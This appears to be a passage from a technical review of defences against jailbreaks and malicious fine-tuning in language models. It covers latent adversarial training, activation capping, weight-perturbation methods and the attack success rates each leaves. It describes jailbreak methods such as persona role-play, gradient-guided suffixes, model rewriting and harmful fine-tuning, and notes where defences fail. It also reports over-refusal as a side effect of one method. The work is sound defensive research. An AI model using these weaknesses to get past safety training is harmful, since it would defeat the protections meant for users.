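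*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much computation adversarial training takes. With Llama-3.1-8B, R2D2, which trains on adversarial texts found by search, needed about 3,750 trillion operations per training example, while latent adversarial training (LAT) needed 167 trillion. On two smaller models, R2D2 took five to six times as much computation as LAT.

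LAT avoids the search by attacking the numbers inside the model. A language model first turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and each layer then turns these vectors into new ones, the activations. Both can change by small amounts, so PGD works on them. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) perturbs the embeddings, and LAT perturbs the activations of one or more layers. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives the objective of LAT for chat models:

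min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ < 6 of [ L(g(f(x) + δ), y) − L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ) ]

f is the part of the model before the perturbation and g is the part after it, while y is a harmless answer and ỹ is a harmful one. The attacker looks for a δ that makes the harmful answer more likely, and training makes the harmless answer more likely despite δ. That paper uses 16 PGD steps per attack. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) credits this approach with making large-scale adversarial training feasible for language models, and proposes a variant meant to cover a wider range of harmful behaviour.

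LAT still takes a lot of computation. He and colleagues estimate that a LAT training step with eight attack steps takes about seven times as much computation as an ordinary training step, and that the attack accounts for two thirds of the total.

### LAT-ReFT

He and colleagues reduce the computation for both the training update and the attack. For the update, they freeze the model and train only a small correction to the activations, h, at one layer:

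h ← h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) changes an activation vector h in only 64 of its thousands of directions, which the matrix R selects. It replaces the vector's components in those directions with learned values, Wh + b, and leaves the rest unchanged. The number of trained parameters is between 0.007% and 0.020% of the model's parameter count.

The attack runs PGD on a smaller copy of the model and applies the resulting perturbation to the full model. The copy lacks a quarter of the units in the feed-forward blocks, which hold about two thirds of the full model's weights. To choose which units to keep, the software multiplies each unit's activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, sums the products over a sample of clean texts, and keeps the units with the largest totals.

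In the main test, models classified film reviews as positive or negative after an attacker had added ten tokens to the end. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, for random tokens and for tokens chosen using the gradient, and the training compute in trillions of operations per example.

| Model | Training | Random tokens | Chosen tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | No defence | 93 | 97 | |
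| | R2D2 | 8 | 58 | 3,750 |
| | CAT | 1 | 8 | 185 |
| | LAT | 0 | 2 | 167 |
| | LAT-ReFT | 5 | 15 | 140 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | No defence | 98 | 99 | |
| | R2D2 | 7 | 35 | 331 |
| | CAT | 3 | 35 | 76 |
| | LAT | 6 | 10 | 66 |
| | LAT-ReFT | 38 | 26 | 39 |
| Pythia-1.4B | No defence | 73 | 97 | |
| | R2D2 | 5 | 19 | 162 |
| | CAT | 4 | 19 | 32 |
| | LAT | 1 | 14 | 29 |
| | LAT-ReFT | 14 | 33 | 20 |

LAT-ReFT used 29.6% less computation than LAT on average, but attacks succeeded more often against it in all six comparisons. The saving was 16% for Llama, 41% for Qwen and 31% for Pythia. Part of the Qwen saving comes from attacking a later layer (18 instead of 8), which means gradients pass back through fewer layers. By He and colleagues' formula, the saving would have been 34% if LAT had attacked the same layer. LAT-ReFT still takes four to six times as much computation as ordinary training of the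 whole model.

LAT-ReFT reduces memory use more than time per step. Peak memory fell from 25.4 to 11.0 GB for Pythia (57%) and from 56.4 to 14.8 GB for Qwen (74%), so LAT-ReFT fits on much smaller GPUs. Time per step fell by 32% for Pythia and 13% for Qwen. He and colleagues do not report measured time or memory for Llama, the largest model.

Results on other tasks, tested only with Pythia, were mixed. On spam detection, chosen tokens fooled LAT-ReFT 8% of the time, compared with 29% for LAT and 11% for R2D2. On a password-checking task, the rates were 52% for LAT-ReFT, 88% for LAT and 4% for R2D2. The texts in that task have 12 to 20 tokens, so adding ten changes them substantially. Resistance to small changes in activations seems to protect poorly against such attacks, and training on real adversarial texts was worth the extra computation on this task.

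The method's results also depend on its settings. With Pythia on film reviews, removing half the units from the copy instead of a quarter raised the success rate of attacks with chosen tokens from 33% to 89%, and removing a random quarter raised it to 95%. With Llama, reducing the number of directions from 64 to 32 raised the rate from 15% to 56%. Correcting only the last token, which the classifier uses for its answer, is not enough because attention carries over the perturbation from earlier tokens. He et al. prove that this can happen, and in a test with Pythia the success rate fell from 61% to 26% when they corrected the last 20 tokens instead of one.

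These experiments cover only classifiers, so they don't show whether LAT-ReFT would stop a chat model from giving harmful answers. The tests are also fairly weak, because the attack with chosen tokens ran for ten rounds, fewer than the searches used to train R2D2. He and colleagues also didn't test attacks designed for their defence, which they leave to future work.

### Capping activations

Activation capping in language models usually limits activations along one chosen direction, whereas the image-classifier version caps every unit. Lu and colleagues use a direction they call the Assistant Axis. They had models answer questions as themselves and as 275 characters, such as a ghost or a consultant, and subtracted the average activation for the characters from the average for the model's normal persona. Many jailbreaks ask the model to play a character who would comply, which tends to move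 its activations away from the normal persona. Capping moves them back:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's position along it. If τ is 10, the software adds 3v to an activation at position 7 and leaves one at position 12 unchanged. The method therefore sets a lower limit, despite its name. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) calls this operation a floor and reserves "cap" for an upper limit.

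Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 combinations of a persona jailbreak and a harmful question. It cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, these jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% cut would still leave success rates of roughly 26% to 35%. The result may be somewhat optimistic, because Lu and colleagues appear to have chosen τ and the layers using the same jailbreaks and benchmarks.

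Capping needs no training and adds negligible computation per token. Finding the axis takes more computation, since Lu and colleagues generated 1,200 answers for each character, but a much smaller sample may be enough. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) used 30 characters and 50 questions, compared with Lu and colleagues' 275 and 240, and obtained almost the same direction for Qwen3-32B (a cosine similarity of 0.964, where 1 means identical).

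Yoo and colleagues also found that a threshold set in English doesn't transfer to other languages. In all 30 other languages they tested, the model's normal activations lay below the English threshold, so capping would alter even ordinary answers. The shift would be largest for languages with little text on the web. They did not measure how this affects the answers, but anyone using capping in several languages would probably have to set a separate threshold for each one.

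A method closer to the capped ReLU limits every coordinate of the activations in a few layers. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, replace each coordinate x with

x′ = α · tanh(β(x − μ)) + μ

where μ is the layer's average, so x′ always stays within α of μ. On Vicuna-7B, a model without much safety training, they measured how often the model withstood four kinds of jailbreak on 50 harmful requests.

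| Jailbreak | No defence | With the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided suffix | 4% | 100% |
| Evolved prompts (AutoDAN) | 6% | 44% |
| Rewriting by another model (PAIR) | 30% | 76% |
| Nested fiction (DeepInception) | 10% | 58% |

The average with the limit is 69.5%, well below the "over 98%" in the paper's abstract, although the same four attacks average 98% on the better-aligned Llama-2. Gao and colleagues tuned the layers, α and β against another version of the gradient-guided attack, which probably helps explain the perfect score in the first row. The limit added less than 1% to the time per request and did not lower the average quality of answers. However, tanh is nearly flat far from μ, so it can mask gradients, as a capped ReLU can.

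Neither capping study includes a model with adversarial training among its baselines, so their results can't show whether capping could replace it.

### Perturbing the weights during safety training

Weight perturbation has an additional use for language models whose weights are public, because an attacker can fine-tune them on harmful answers. PATCHER, from *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), simulates this during safety training. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful answers for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then trains the original model on safe answers for 1,000 steps with the loss

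0.5 · L(θ + δ) + 0.5 · L(θ)

and repeats the whole cycle 15 times. AWP, by contrast, finds a new and much more tightly limited perturbation for every update. Because PATCHER reuses δ, a cycle takes 300 passes for the attack and 2,000 for the defence, or 2.3 times the 1,000 passes of ordinary fine-tuning. The measured times agree, at 2.25 hours and 1.00 hour. Running the attack and defence in parallel shortened training to 1.55 hours but raised total memory use from 44 to 91 GB.

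The PATCHER experiments include a direct comparison with LAT on jailbreak prompts, using Qwen2.5-1.5B. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Training | Gradient-guided suffix | Harmful examples in the prompt | Rewriting by another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 53.5 | 12.0 | 95.5 |
| LAT | 47.0 | 6.5 | 55.0 |
| PATCHER | 15.0 | 1.5 | 53.5 |

PATCHER did much better than LAT against the first attack and about as well against the third. This is a better result than SAM's on image classifiers, where SAM was much less effective than adversarial training. But the paper gives no training time for LAT, so PATCHER and LAT may have used very different amounts of computation. The paper's main test of usefulness is mathematics after further fine-tuning, which would not show whether the model refuses too many harmless requests.

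PATCHER's benefit against malicious fine-tuning depended on the attacker's data. When the data came from the same source as the training data, PATCHER lowered the attack's success rate on one benchmark from 56.0% to 18.2%. With data from a different source, the success rate fell only from 76.1% to 71.4%.

ShaPO is closer to SAM and uses less computation. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) applies it while a model learns to prefer safe answers over unsafe ones. ShaPO perturbs only the 1% of units most aligned with a direction that separates safe from unsafe answers. In a preliminary experiment, fewer than 0.5% of units accounted for over 80% of the rise in loss under a worst-case perturbation. A perturbed update takes two passes, but ShaPO perturbs only every T steps, so it averages 1 + 1/T passes per step. With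 T = 5, that is 20% more than ordinary training. Yang and colleagues report consistent safety gains over other ways of learning from preferences, including when some training labels were wrong. They did not compare ShaPO with adversarial training.

SAM also helped with removing dangerous knowledge from a model. In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025), jailbreak prompts recovered much of the knowledge removed by ordinary unlearning, but not after unlearning with SAM. Random weight changes also worked, although they barely helped in the AWP experiments on images.

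### Keeping the model close to its original behaviour

TRADES balances clean accuracy against robustness with a KL penalty. The direct equivalent for a chat model would combine adversarial training with a KL penalty that keeps its answers to ordinary prompts close to those of the original model. The two closest methods that Zhang, Birrell and colleagues tested each do part of this.

CAT adds an ordinary training loss on harmless prompts and good answers, without a KL term. Continuous adversarial preference optimization (CAPO) uses no harmless prompts. For a harmful prompt x with a safe answer y and a harmful answer ŷ, its loss is

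( log[ f(y | x + δ) / f₀(y | x) ] − log[ f(ŷ | x + δ) / f₀(ŷ | x) ] − 1/(2β) )²

where f₀ is the original model and δ is the attack on the embeddings. The loss is zero when the odds of the safe answer over the harmful one, under attack, are e^(1/(2β)) times the original model's odds without an attack. With β = 0.25, that is about 7.4 times. Going further raises the loss again, which discourages the model from drifting too far. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues describe this as implicitly minimising the KL divergence from the original model. But the comparison uses only harmful prompts, so it protects answers to ordinary ones only indirectly.

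The paper's own method, WARDEN, can be added to either loss. It gives more weight to examples with a higher loss under attack, in proportion to exp(loss/(λ + κ)), where λ adapts during training and κ is fixed. If two examples have losses of 1 and 3 and λ + κ = 1, the second gets 88% of the weight instead of half. WARDEN also contains a KL term, which limits how unequal the weights can become rather than constraining the model's predictions.

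Each comparison tests WARDEN as an addition to adversarial training, starting from the same model and changing only the weighting. With CAPO, WARDEN lowered the average success rate of four attacks from 44.1% to 20.6% on Mistral-7B and from 22.6% to 12.1% on Zephyr-7B. With CAT on Mistral-7B, it lowered the rate from 10.0% to about 5.7%. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues report that WARDEN requires computation comparable to the original methods, which is plausible because it changes only how it averages the losses.

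Stronger weighting can also make a model refuse too much. On Llama-3-8B, one version of WARDEN lowered the attack success rate from 6.25% with plain CAT to zero, but the model scored only 65% on the simple harmless requests. Another version, which recalculates λ at every step, lowered the attack success rate to 4.5% and kept general performance close to that of plain CAT.
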